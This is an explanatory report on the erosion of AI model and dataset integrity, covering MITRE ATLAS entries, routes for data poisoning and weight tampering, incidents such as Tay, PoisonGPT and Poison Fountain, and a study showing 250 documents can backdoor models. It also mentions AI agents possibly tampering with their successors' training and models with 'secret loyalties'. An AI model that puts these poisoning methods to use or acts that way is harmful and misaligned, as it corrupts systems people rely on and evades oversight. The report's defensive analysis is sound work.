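# Erosion of AI model integrity and dataset integrity: the attack objectives and how they are detected

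## What eroding integrity means, and what there is to protect

An attacker erodes the integrity of an AI system by deliberately making it less reliable, so that its owners lose confidence in it and spend money and labour fixing it. The attacker need not steal anything or force any particular mistake. The standard description comes from *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, revises several times a year. *ATLAS* has separate entries for eroding the integrity of models and of datasets.

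The model entry, "Erode AI Model Integrity" (AML.T0031), dates from May 2021. It describes an adversary who feeds a model adversarial data, meaning inputs modified to make the model go wrong, to "erode confidence in the system over time". The victim's staff spend time and money trying to fix the system, and meanwhile they do by hand the work it was supposed to automate. The dataset entry, "Erode Dataset Integrity" (AML.T0059), dates from March 2025 and is one sentence long. It describes an adversary who poisons or manipulates portions of a dataset so that the data becomes less useful, people trust it less, and users waste effort correcting errors.

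MITRE organizes ATLAS by "tactic", meaning an attacker's goal at a given stage, and puts both entries under Impact, the last of sixteen tactics. Impact covers attempts to manipulate, interrupt or destroy AI systems and data, or to undermine confidence in them. MITRE makes two points about Impact that matter for detection: business processes can look fine after an attacker has altered them, and an attacker may use the damage to cover a breach of confidentiality. In the second case, the team repairing the model could miss the theft.

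MITRE gives the corruption of training data its own entry, Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), under Persistence, the tactic of keeping a foothold. Dataset erosion is a purpose that the act of poisoning can serve, so the same tampered file can belong under both headings.

Each entry also has a maturity label, which MITRE added in September 2025 (*Updates*, 2025). "Feasible" means that a technique has worked in research, "Demonstrated" that it has worked in a red team exercise (a rehearsed attack by friendly testers) or on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a real attacker has used it in a real incident. In the July 2026 release of ATLAS, model erosion is "Realized" and dataset erosion is "Demonstrated". The labels record the best evidence for a technique, so one incident is enough for "Realized". They don't measure how often anyone uses the technique or how much harm it does.

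### From dataset to deployed model

A dataset is a collection of examples. In the simplest case each example pairs an input with a label, the answer that a person or a program has recorded as correct. Imagine an insurer with 100,000 letters from customers, each labelled with the department that ought to handle it. Training is the procedure that turns this collection into a model. The model is a large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the model's answers agree with the labels as closely as possible. In symbols, it searches for weights *w* that make the following average small:

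L(w) = (1/n) × [ℓ(x₁, y₁; w) + ℓ(x₂, y₂; w) + … + ℓ(xₙ, yₙ; w)]

Here *n* is the number of examples, *x* is an input, *y* is its label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's answer departs from the label. The formula treats true and false labels alike. If somebody mislabels 2,000 of the insurer's letters, 2 per cent of the terms penalise the right answer, and training fits the weights to them as it does to the rest. How much accuracy the model loses depends on which letters are mislabelled and on the kind of model.

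Developers train large language models the same way on text, using the next word of each passage as the label. An attacker can therefore poison a model by publishing text that its developers later collect. After this first stage, developers usually train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples and on people's judgements of its answers.

A deployed model is one that its owner has put to work. It receives new inputs, but its weights stay fixed until somebody retrains it. User feedback, such as ratings, complaints and corrections, often goes into the next round of training, which makes it a dataset that strangers can write to. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with advanced AI systems, describes how attackers might use this feedback without entering the developer's systems. They draw undesirable answers out of a model and reward them with a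 thumbs-up, so that the developer's own improvement process shifts the model's behaviour.

Damage to a dataset can affect every model trained on it. Suppose the insurer uses its letters to train one model that routes mail and another that flags suspected fraud, and later to adapt a chatbot for its staff. The false labels affect all three models, and may affect any model the insurer builds by adapting one of them. Correcting the dataset does not correct the models. MITRE notes in the poisoning entry that the behaviour can persist in a trained model after the poisoned data is no longer accessible. The owner has to retrain the models or find another way to undo the changes to their weights.

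Damage is harder to find in the weights than in the data. Banerjee and Aarne compare this with ordinary software, where developers write explicit instructions and a security tool can flag a changed line. The effect of poisoned examples, however, spreads through the model's learned behaviour and leaves no obvious trace in the finished system.

The insurer's tests are also at risk. Developers commonly set aside part of the dataset to score the model. If 2 per cent of the labels in that part are false, a model that routed every letter correctly would score 98 per cent, and a model that had learned the attacker's pattern could score higher. The baseline, which is the trusted copy or earlier measurement that an owner compares later results with, therefore needs as much protection as the training data and the weights.

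### When the response is part of the damage

An attacker who steals a model's weights or fools a fraud detector gains directly from the attack, while one who erodes integrity gains from how the victim responds. The attacker gains nothing from a misrouted letter itself, but benefits when the insurer has to investigate and recheck its work, when clerks go back to sorting mail by hand, and when a manager decides that the system was never any good.

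Checking a dataset for false labels can take far more work than planting them. Suppose the insurer learns that an unknown number of its labels are false. If checking one letter takes thirty seconds, checking all 100,000 takes about 833 hours, or nearly five months of one person's full-time work. That total is the same whether the attacker changed 2,000 labels or 20, because it depends on the size of the dataset and how far the owner can narrow the search, and hardly at all on the attacker's effort. A credible but false claim to have altered labels might create the same amount of work.

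So a defender can lose by reacting as well as by failing to react. Withdrawing a damaged model may be the right decision and still be what the attacker wanted. Warning signs still matter, because a model left running on bad data harms the people who rely on it. But a good detector also limits the work of responding. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean items, the insurer has to reread about 1,000 clean letters at every full screening, and that wasted effort helps the attacker. A check that narrows the trouble to one supplier, one week or one batch of labels is much more useful than an alarm that only shows there is trouble somewhere, because it reduces the 833 hours.

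A decline is an erosion attack only if someone intended it, but a chart of falling accuracy cannot show intent. Drift, the ordinary change over time in the data a model receives or in what the right answers are, can produce the same chart without an attacker.

### Attacks that resemble erosion

Evasion means getting one input past a model, for example a piece of malware past a malware detector. Evasion and erosion use almost entirely the same tools. According to MITRE, an adversary may optimise the same crafted inputs either to evade a model or to erode its integrity. But an attacker evading a detector wants its owner to keep trusting it so that the attack keeps working, while an attacker eroding its integrity wants people to eventually notice the failures and resent them. An investigator may find an evasion in a single logged input but can see erosion only across many.

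A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. An attacker who plants one also relies on the owner trusting the model. Without the trigger, a well-made backdoored model performs about as well as a clean one, so a test of average accuracy gives a normal result. Model erosion, by contrast, lowers that average or the score on some tasks that matter to users, so a defender has at least something to measure.

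Denial of service makes a system slow or unreachable. The attacker floods it with requests or sends inputs that need large amounts of useless computation. Owners tend to find out within minutes, and the answers that still get through are as good as before. MITRE separately lists cost harvesting, where the attacker runs up the victim's computing bill.

The MITRE technique closest to erosion is "Spamming AI System with Chaff Data" (AML.T0046), named after the metal strips that aircraft drop to confuse radar. The attacker sends junk that raises the number of detections, so analysts waste time reviewing and correcting the results. With AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves and ask a person to approve certain steps, the junk can be large numbers of trivial events and approval requests. MITRE labels the technique only "Feasible", and the countermeasures it lists are limiting the number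 of queries and requiring users to identify themselves.

Chaff attacks waste labour, as erosion does, but they do it through the volume of junk they send. They leave the stored data and the weights unchanged, and the workload falls back when the junk stops. A chaff attack can still become dataset erosion if tired analysts start approving wrong answers and their corrections feed the next round of training.

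### Integrity, availability and sabotage

Security practice divides what it protects into three properties, and Banerjee and Aarne apply them to AI as follows.

- Confidentiality is the secrecy of the weights, the training data, users' inputs and the model's outputs. Theft of weights violates it.
- Integrity is the assurance that nobody has tampered with the weights, the training data or the infrastructure that trains and runs the model. A backdoor violates it.
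- Availability is reliable service with little downtime. Denial of service violates it.

They argue that the market already protects availability, because an outage costs revenue at once, and that companies and governments give integrity too little attention. Slow erosion fits that argument well, since it doesn't look like an outage on any single day.

Specialists disagree about how to classify a general fall in performance. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks partly by the property that the attacker wants to violate. The OECD's summary of the scheme lists these properties as availability, integrity and privacy. In slides on the taxonomy, Vassilev describes an availability breakdown as disrupting "timely and reliable access" to the model, an integrity violation as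 causing incorrect output, and a privacy compromise as exposing information about the training data.

Taken literally, "incorrect output" covers every wrong answer, including those of a model that has become worse at everything. But poisoning researchers tend to call an attack that worsens general performance an availability attack, because a model that answers promptly but badly gives nobody reliable access to anything useful. They reserve "integrity" for poisoning that leaves the model usable and makes it wrong only where the attacker chooses. The first place to look for model erosion in NIST's taxonomy is therefore the availability heading, although MITRE uses the word "integrity" for it.

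MITRE's own wording also fits poorly with the security sense of "integrity". In the ATLAS entry, the attacker degrades a model with adversarial inputs. These inputs change nothing in storage, including the weights the owner approved, so any check for tampering will pass. They reduce the model's reliability and the owner's confidence in it.

Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks into sabotage, which degrades a model's capabilities, and subversion, which makes the model advance the attacker's interests. Sabotage can leave a model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, less aware of its situation or wasteful of computing power. Subversion ranges from a general political slant through backdoors to "secret loyalties", where a model would scheme for the attacker without any trigger. Model erosion falls mostly under sabotage, though it concerns lost confidence in the model rather than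 lost capability. A modest loss of capability where users notice it can greatly reduce their confidence.

They consider sabotage relatively easy to catch with performance monitoring and standard tests. That is surely right for a sharp drop in performance, but less convincing for a slow decline. On a test of 1,000 questions, the score of a model that is right 90 per cent of the time will vary by about one percentage point through chance alone. An attacker who lowers the model's accuracy by half a point a month stays within that range from one month to the next, but has lowered it by six points by the end of a year. To notice the decline, the owner has to compare the latest score with the original baseline instead of with last month's score.

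Here, integrity means that nobody has altered the data or model without authority *and* that it can still be relied on for its purpose. The second condition extends the term to problems caused by adversarial inputs and bad feedback, which a check for tampering would miss. Model erosion and dataset erosion are the two aims in ATLAS, whatever method an attacker uses. MITRE also applies the model entry this broadly, in one case study using it for a model whose weights researchers had edited. Poisoning means adding, changing or relabelling training data to change the resulting model. It is indiscriminate when it is meant to worsen performance in general and targeted when it is meant to change behaviour only on chosen inputs, topics or groups. Availability refers only to whether the service responds.

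### The countermeasures MITRE lists

MITRE's July 2026 release links four countermeasures to model erosion and two to dataset erosion. The last column below assesses how well each would work against the slow decline that defines the attack.

| Aim | Countermeasure | What it does | Would it reveal a decline over months? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model erosion | Predictive AI Model Hardening | Trains the model to keep its performance on adversarial inputs | No |
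| Model erosion | Predictive AI Ensembles | Combines several different models, so that fooling one is not enough | Not by itself, though growing disagreement between the models would be a clue |
| Model erosion | Predictive AI Input Restoration | Cleans each input before the model receives it | No |
| Model erosion | Predictive AI Adversarial Input Detection | Looks for suspicious inputs and query patterns and blocks them | Partly: it counts attempts it recognises and does not measure accuracy |
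| Dataset erosion | Sanitize Training Data | Finds and removes or repairs poisoned data | Partly, where the owner repeats it and compares the results |
| Dataset erosion | Maintain AI Dataset Provenance | Records each dataset's source and every modification | It shows changes to the data, not their effect on a model |

All four countermeasures for model erosion act during use, either on inputs or on how the model handles them. They follow from the entry's wording, but they do nothing about a model that learned its errors in training. MITRE applies the entry to predictive AI (systems that classify or score), generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and agents, but all four are named as countermeasures for predictive AI.

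Validate AI Model is the countermeasure closest to monitoring for decline. In it, MITRE recommends testing a model for backdoors and other adversarial influence, and monitoring for drift in the training data and in the relation between inputs and correct answers, because such drift may indicate tampering. MITRE links this countermeasure to Training Data Poisoning but to neither erosion entry. It links six other countermeasures to Training Data Poisoning, including access controls, a full inventory of a system's components, and red team exercises that plant poisoned records to test whether drift detection and other safeguards work. Both erosion entries also omit telemetry logging, the routine recording of a deployed model's inputs and outputs, which is needed to reconstruct a decline.

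MITRE's separate catalogue of defensive techniques, D3FEND, does not fill the gap. D3FEND connects attacks to defences through artifacts, which are files and other digital objects. Its pages for the two aims, *Erode AI Model Integrity* and *Erode Dataset Integrity*, repeat the definitions from ATLAS and carry a notice that nobody has yet defined any artifacts for them.

The catalogue doesn't link drift monitoring to erosion, but this is weak evidence about whether monitoring works, because the link may simply not have been added yet. Drift monitoring is as relevant to erosion as to poisoning. Anyone who builds a detection plan from the catalogue's entry on erosion will find six countermeasures, none of which measures a deployed model's accuracy over time. The monitoring advice is in the entry on poisoning, because the catalogue lists it under the means of attack rather than the aim.

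## Who attacks this way, by which routes, and what has happened so far

Anyone who can use a model can send it adversarial inputs. All the other ways of eroding a model or a dataset require being able to change something the owner relies on, such as a label, a rating, a training program or the file of weights. So a detection plan starts with finding out who can make those changes, and they usually include people who don't work for the owner.

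### Listing the routes into a system

The procedure starts from the deployed model and works backwards.

1. Find the file of weights that is answering users today, and list every person, program and supplier able to replace it.
2. Find the training run that produced the file, and list everyone able to change its code, its settings or the machines it ran on.
3. List every dataset in that run, including the test data, and where each one came from.
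4. For each source, ask who can add or change an item without anybody else approving it.
5. Look for loops, where users' ratings, corrections or conversations come back as training data.
6. For each route, write down the access an attacker would need, the trace a change would leave, who keeps that trace and for how long.

If the owner adapted the model from somebody else's, the same questions apply to the original, though its supplier may not answer them.

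The insurer with 100,000 labelled letters gets them from customers, so anyone can add an input by sending a letter. A contractor supplies the labels. Clerks move misrouted letters to the right department, and each move becomes a new label. Three engineers can start a training run, and one of them downloaded the free model that the staff chatbot was built from. An ordinary list of people with access to the AI system would include only the three engineers.

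| Route | Access the attacker needs | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Public web data | None inside the company; a website or an account on a forum or code-sharing site | The page, the crawler's dated copy of it, and the edit history if the host keeps one |
| Purchased or contracted labels | A job at the labelling firm, or a login there | Labeller, batch and time for each label, if the contract makes the supplier hand them over |
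| User feedback that feeds retraining | An ordinary user account, or many | Account, time and rating, next to the logged answer |
| Insiders in the training pipeline | A legitimate login to data, code or machines | Access logs, code history and job records, unless the insider can edit them |
| Replacement of the weights | Write access to the place where the model is stored, or a convincing fake source | A file that no longer matches the approved one, and an upload record |

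The public web is the cheapest route for poisoning training data. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that went into the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model. Users could then get past the model's safety rules. But Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of poisoning "spray and pray", because the attacker can't control whether the text gets through the developer's filters, enters a training run or has the intended effect. Some attackers improve their odds by changing a page after a dataset's compilers have listed it (a split-view attack) or just before the compilers copy it (a frontrunning attack). Both attacks come up again under provenance.

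Many chatbots also search the web while answering, so a false page can affect their answers without being used in training. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes making a web page that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs and put the writer first. Leading chatbots were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, which is almost certainly too fast for training to be the cause, despite the post's title. Because the page did not change the models' weights, removing it may correct the error, but retraining would not.

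Labels and other data for the later stages of training mostly come from private sources, so Banerjee and Aarne treat poisoning them as an insider's attack. They think companies probably vet this data less strictly than web data, because people expect outsiders to poison the web. An insider can also read the filters and write data that passes them. If a model's owner buys labels, the insider may work for the vendor, which would then also hold the records needed to identify the attacker. Banerjee and Aarne call user feedback "semi-public" because users create it and the developer holds it. It can be traced fairly well, although an attacker can spread the ratings over many accounts.

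Model weights are exposed in more places than owners may expect. MITRE describes a 2023 study in which the security company Trend Micro found over 8,000 private registries (stores of packaged software) open to the internet by mistake. About 70 per cent gave outsiders write access, and the open registries held more than 1,000 different AI models. Separately, a researcher set up accounts impersonating real organisations on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Employees mistook the accounts for official ones and asked to join, and the researcher could then replace any model they uploaded.

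Banerjee and Aarne consider crude tampering with weights easy to spot. An attacker who sets weights to zero leaves the zeros behind, and one who adds random noise makes the model's error jump above the value that developers logged with the last saved copy. They worry more about a swap, where the attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the real one with it. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. Checking the hash would expose all three attacks, as long as the owner had already recorded the hash of the right file.

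### Tay and VirusTotal: poisoning by the public

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers had trained Tay on anonymised public data and lines by professional comedians, and meant it to pick up more language from the people it talked to. A few hours after the launch, a post on the message board 4chan urged readers to flood Tay with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. Within 16 hours Tay had sent more than 95,000 tweets, many of them abusive. Twitter users protested and Microsoft suspended the account. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". A week later Tay briefly came back by accident, and Microsoft then retired it.

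It is hard to tell how much of this Tay had learned. Many of the worst tweets came from a "repeat after me" function that let users make the bot post whatever they typed, and in those cases nobody had changed the model. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had apparently set no automatic filter even for racist terms. Users did not dictate all of Tay's offensive answers, however. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler". IEEE Spectrum takes this as evidence that Tay had absorbed its attackers' language. That is plausible, but a bot trained on public data might have produced such a sentence without learning from them. One way to find out would have been to put the same question to a copy of Tay saved on the morning of the launch.

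A less famous case from 2020 is a better example of dataset erosion. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which is malware that locks files and demands payment. According to MITRE, somebody had submitted many samples of it in a short time to VirusTotal, a platform for sharing suspicious files. The samples all had the same compile time and their code was 74 to 98 per cent similar, because the sender had used a tool to generate variants of a single original. Some variants would not run but still counted as members of the family. A malware detector trained on them would learn to flag broken, harmless files.

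Nobody has identified the sender or the purpose. MITRE labels dataset erosion only "Demonstrated", but this incident looks like a real instance because a stranger filled a shared dataset with junk that analysts had to sort out. It happened five years before MITRE wrote the dataset entry, which may be why MITRE does not connect the two.

### ByteDance: an insider in the training pipeline

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with a model training task, the South China Morning Post quoted the company as saying. The case became public in October through posts on Chinese social media. The posts, as summarised by Fortune (2024), alleged that a trainee had injected code and altered parameters on a group of computers used for training, causing up to $10 million in damage. Some also said the intern had sat in meetings about the problem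 while "pretending to be clueless".

ByteDance rejected rumours of losses running to millions of dollars and thousands of graphics processors, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*. In November it sued the former intern, Tian Keyu, in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court. *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (Xu, 2024) reported that the company wanted 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) for its losses, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. Chinese companies often sue employees, but a claim this large against an intern is unusual, as Insurance Journal (2024) noted. The company's figure is about a ninth of the rumoured one. Neither is reliable, since a company has reason to understate damage in public and overstate it in court.

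TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) gives the fullest version of ByteDance's allegations. The company alleges that Tian tampered with a research project of its commercial technology team in June and July 2024, out of dissatisfaction with how resources were allocated. It says its official projects and other business were unaffected. Xu's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance for USD1.1 Million Wins Global AI Paper Award* (2024) reports that an image generation paper Tian co-wrote won an award in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. ByteDance had published the paper with Peking University. Neither the court nor the company appears to have announced a verdict since, so the allegations remain unproven.

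The press coverage leaves out how ByteDance found the interference, which defenders would most like to know. If the posts about the meetings are accurate, colleagues knew for some time that training was going wrong and treated it as a technical fault. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of attack, in which someone plants bugs or inefficiencies in training infrastructure, quite plausible. They leave it out of their analysis because it doesn't target the model itself, so the analysis doesn't cover the best-known insider case.

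### PoisonGPT and Clearview AI: what an intruder could do

PoisonGPT was a 2023 demonstration by Mithril Security, a company developing a product to prove where models come from. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin edited the weights of GPT-J-6B, an openly available language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. On ToxiGen, a toxic-language benchmark, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 per cent.

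They conclude that benchmarks can hardly detect such edits. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a benchmark about toxic language would not be expected to detect a false belief about the Moon. A test of historical knowledge with a question on the subject might have detected it. The edit does weaken the claim that tampering with weights leaves clear signs, since it produced neither rows of zeros nor a general rise in errors. Comparing the file's hash with the original's would still have exposed the edit immediately.

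The model did almost no practical damage. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reported that users had downloaded it just over 40 times when Hugging Face disabled it. Huynh, Mithril's chief executive, told Vice that the downloaders probably knew what they were getting and that the consequences were "minor". Nobody had caught the model by testing it, and Hugging Face acted only after Mithril publicly admitted that it was malicious. A Hugging Face spokesperson agreed that the origin of models and data matters, but also pointed out that Mithril's account of the affair advertised the company.

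The Clearview AI case involved even less damage. Clearview sells a facial recognition tool that police forces use. According to MITRE, its code repository was password-protected but configured so that anybody could register an account. In April 2020, press reports revealed that a researcher from the security firm spiderSilk had got in and found working credentials, copies of Clearview's applications, and keys to storage holding 70,000 video samples. MITRE notes that somebody with access to the training data could have made the deployed model misidentify people. There is no sign that anyone did, but leaked keys are still a possible route of attack, because an outsider can use them to get the same access as an insider, and the activity will appear in the logs under a legitimate name.

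### Poison Fountain: an open campaign

In January 2026 an anonymous group launched Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to help damage language models. *The Register* first reported the project on 11 January, and *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) quotes from that site's interview with one of the organisers. The group provides links to a practically endless supply of bad training data, and site owners hide the links in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to follow. The data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. Red Hot Cyber, also relying on *The Register*, reports that the group has five members, some of them employees of major American AI companies, and that they were encouraged by an Anthropic experiment in which a small number of malicious documents was enough to affect a model.

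The organisers say they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that "machine intelligence is a threat to the human species", and in response "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". They don't expect regulation to work, because the technology has already spread around the world. "What's left is weapons," one organiser told *The Register*, describing poisoning as an attack on a model's "cognitive integrity". No other case comes as close to declaring the aim that ATLAS describes.

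Some developers have built the idea into software. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plug-in for a popular type of forum software, adds the hidden links to every page shown to visitors who haven't logged in. *miasma 0.1.14*, a small server program, uses the group's data as its default source. The existence of these tools doesn't show how many sites serve the data. By default, the plug-in also publishes the standard notice asking crawlers to stay away from the poisoned pages, so it can harm only companies whose crawlers ignore such notices. Its developer presumably intends this. Landymore doubted from the start that many sites would join or that AI companies would have much trouble filtering the data out. There is still no public evidence that the data has made any model worse.

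AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a related campaign by a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning. The group started in January 2026 and had 46,000 followers by August. After a round of coordinated posts, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo for some time included the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. One of the posts also gave the vice president's age as 205. The error has since disappeared. As in the hot dog case, a search tool had probably retrieved the posts while composing its answers, without any model having learned from them.

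Reddit told AdNews that its recent improvements had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, but that it had taken no action against the group because the group's content was clearly satire. Robbie Ford, a researcher at Monash University in Australia, called such attacks "pretty effective" and compared them to the work of marketers who write web pages in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. If the comparison holds, a filter that looks for coordinated posting will catch advertisers and pranksters as well as saboteurs.

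### The case for poisoning as protest, and the objections

Three academics at Monash defend data poisoning as a response to injustice rather than to the risk of human extinction. *In the face of rampant AI, is data poisoning a new form* (Stuff, 2026) places it in a tradition that includes Rosa Parks's protest on a segregated bus and hotel workers who put salt in the sugar bowls. The academics cite a long-held view among philosophers that people may be justified in breaking the law when lawful practices cause serious injustice. They argue that if AI companies operate with the state's approval in ways that damage privacy, copyright, secure work or safety, then poisoning their data "may constitute ethical civil disobedience". They point to the British creative industries, where critics of generative AI speak of theft on an industrial scale that threatens more than 2.4 million jobs. They accept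 that poisoners may be committing crimes under American or British computer misuse laws.

They rely on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that civil disobedience could stabilise a constitutional system. But Rawls also required the act to be public and those who commit it to be willing to face the legal consequences, which is awkward for poisoners. Poison Fountain published its purpose, but its organisers won't give their names, and the method depends on links that human visitors can't see.

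The Monash academics raise the most serious objection themselves. People trust AI systems too much, so they may go on believing a poisoned model, and the poisoning would add to the harms it was meant to resist. This is a strategic problem as well as an ethical one, because a protest of this kind works by making AI so unreliable that people give it up or companies change course. If users don't notice the errors, they are harmed and the companies feel no pressure.

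TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* argues that the big commercial models are difficult to poison because their makers filter and review their data. The greater worry is AI in hospitals, banks and government agencies, which often depends on narrower datasets and weaker checks. The article doesn't give an example of poisoned data reaching such a system by accident, and a model trained only on a hospital's own records would never be exposed to a forum's hidden links. But someone who publishes poisoned data cannot choose who collects it, and a small developer is less likely to catch it than a large one.

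This objection has less force against artists who treat their own pictures with Nightshade, a tool that disrupts the training of image models, because a developer who leaves the pictures alone loses nothing. Such tools may not achieve much, though. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, a Polish survey of these methods, cites research which found that people can often get round such tools by simply enlarging or shrinking the image. A copyist can also try one method after another against the one form of protection the artist has settled on. Wilkowski is sceptical of manipulating prompts too, since it affects one user or one system until the company updates its defences. In Wilkowski's view, an effective attack would have to make AI useless everywhere, at least for some critical tasks, and corrupting training data is at most an attempt at that.

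### Who is likely to attack

Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states as the most likely attackers on advanced AI systems, because states have the motive, the money and a history of similar operations. Insiders are moderately likely to attack. The threat of prosecution deters them, but they already have access and know where monitoring is weak. Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that has tested American computer crime law against an employee who corrupts a model through access the employer granted. Terrorist organisations are also moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, and would probably be limited to crude poisoning of public datasets. AI agents with their own goals might one day tamper with the training of their successors, though Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the ability. They leave out profit-seeking criminals, who can earn more from ransomware or stolen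 weights.

The ranking covers every attack on integrity, including backdoors and secret loyalties, but it changes when the attacker only wants to make a model worse. Banerjee and Aarne concede in a footnote that states are unlikely to invest much in sabotage at current levels of AI capability. States have historically sabotaged weapons programmes and critical infrastructure, but Banerjee and Aarne think AI is not yet instrumental to weapons development. They also see no urgent race between the United States and China to build human-level AI. They expect sabotage by states to become plausible once either of those conditions changes, perhaps soon.

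The people in the known cases include message-board users having fun, an intern with an alleged grievance, a company with a product to promote, and activists who think AI is dangerous or unjust. Only the intern fits one of Banerjee and Aarne's categories. Pranksters and protesters use the crude methods that Banerjee and Aarne expect from terrorists, but they face less risk and there are far more of them. An owner who plans only for foreign intelligence services will probably pay too little attention to attacks made through the feedback button.

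### Whether any case shows erosion over time

MITRE labels its entry on model erosion "Realized" and links it to Tay, PoisonGPT and Clearview AI. PoisonGPT was an exercise, as the copy of MITRE's record in PromptRiskDB's *PoisonGPT* confirms, and it changed one fact. At Clearview, nobody is known to have altered anything. Tay did have real attackers, and the public lost confidence in it, but it failed publicly within a day and had no useful job that staff then had to do by hand. The label is correct by MITRE's rules, but defenders can learn very little from it about slow decline.

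There is no recorded case of a deployed model getting worse over several months because of an attack. The closest is at ByteDance, which alleges two months of interference in a project whose team presumably spent time looking for the cause. That target was a model in training, and no figures for its performance are public. Poison Fountain is meant to work over time but has no demonstrated effect.

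Such attacks may be rare, but they may also go unrecognised, since a slow decline looks like ordinary drift and a company that did uncover an attack would have little reason to publish it. The way the known cases came to light makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Tay's attackers acted in public, the people behind PoisonGPT and Poison Fountain announced what they had done, and an outside researcher found the gap in Clearview's security. Only the VirusTotal samples are known to have been discovered because a defender was monitoring the numbers and noticed something odd.

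## How much corrupted data it takes to damage a model

The smaller the share of corrupted data an attack needs, the harder that data is to find. If an attacker must falsify one label in ten to make the insurer's model noticeably worse, a clerk who rereads 50 letters at random will almost certainly find a false one. If 250 false items are enough in a collection of 100 million, the clerk would have to read about 277,000 to have an even chance of finding one. Automatic filters also do worse when false items are rare, because they raise more false alarms for each false item they catch.

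In published research, the corrupted share of the data ranges from less than one part in 600,000 to more than half, mostly because attackers' goals differ. An attacker needs a small number of documents to teach a model a hidden response to a trigger, but must corrupt a large share of its data to make it worse at everything.

### 250 documents, whatever the size of the model

Researchers used to express the amount of corrupted data needed to damage a model as a share of its training data, typically 0.1 per cent. Developers train larger models on more text, so if that share were fixed, an attacker would need more corrupted data to poison a larger model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in the largest experiment of its kind at the time, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic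 and the Alan Turing Institute.

They trained language models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Every size got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions and repeated every combination with three random seeds, which made 72 models. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

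The experiment measured the attack's success by having the models continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, and a rise of more than 50 here meant visibly garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed.

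The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so the share for the largest model works out as follows:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016 per cent

The same documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the 12 billion tokens used to train the 600-million-parameter model. Their share was more than twenty times smaller for the largest model, but the backdoor worked equally well. If poisoning required 0.1 per cent of the training data, the older figure, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 such documents to poison the largest model.

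Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. First, they continued training an existing model, Pythia, to give it a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples in the training data predicted the attack's success, even though their share of the data varied from 0.1 to 5 per cent. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo a similar backdoor through fine-tuning, which is the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples brought the success rate above 80 per cent, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

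The backdoors weakened somewhat when training continued on clean data. In Pythia the attack's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned data had been spread through the earlier training. Souly and colleagues tested only three such arrangements and did not derive a general rule from them. Brief training on corrective examples worked much faster, reducing the success rate to almost nothing in Pythia and to below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But those examples taught the models to answer in English, the behaviour that the backdoor disrupted, and a defender will not usually know which behaviour to correct.

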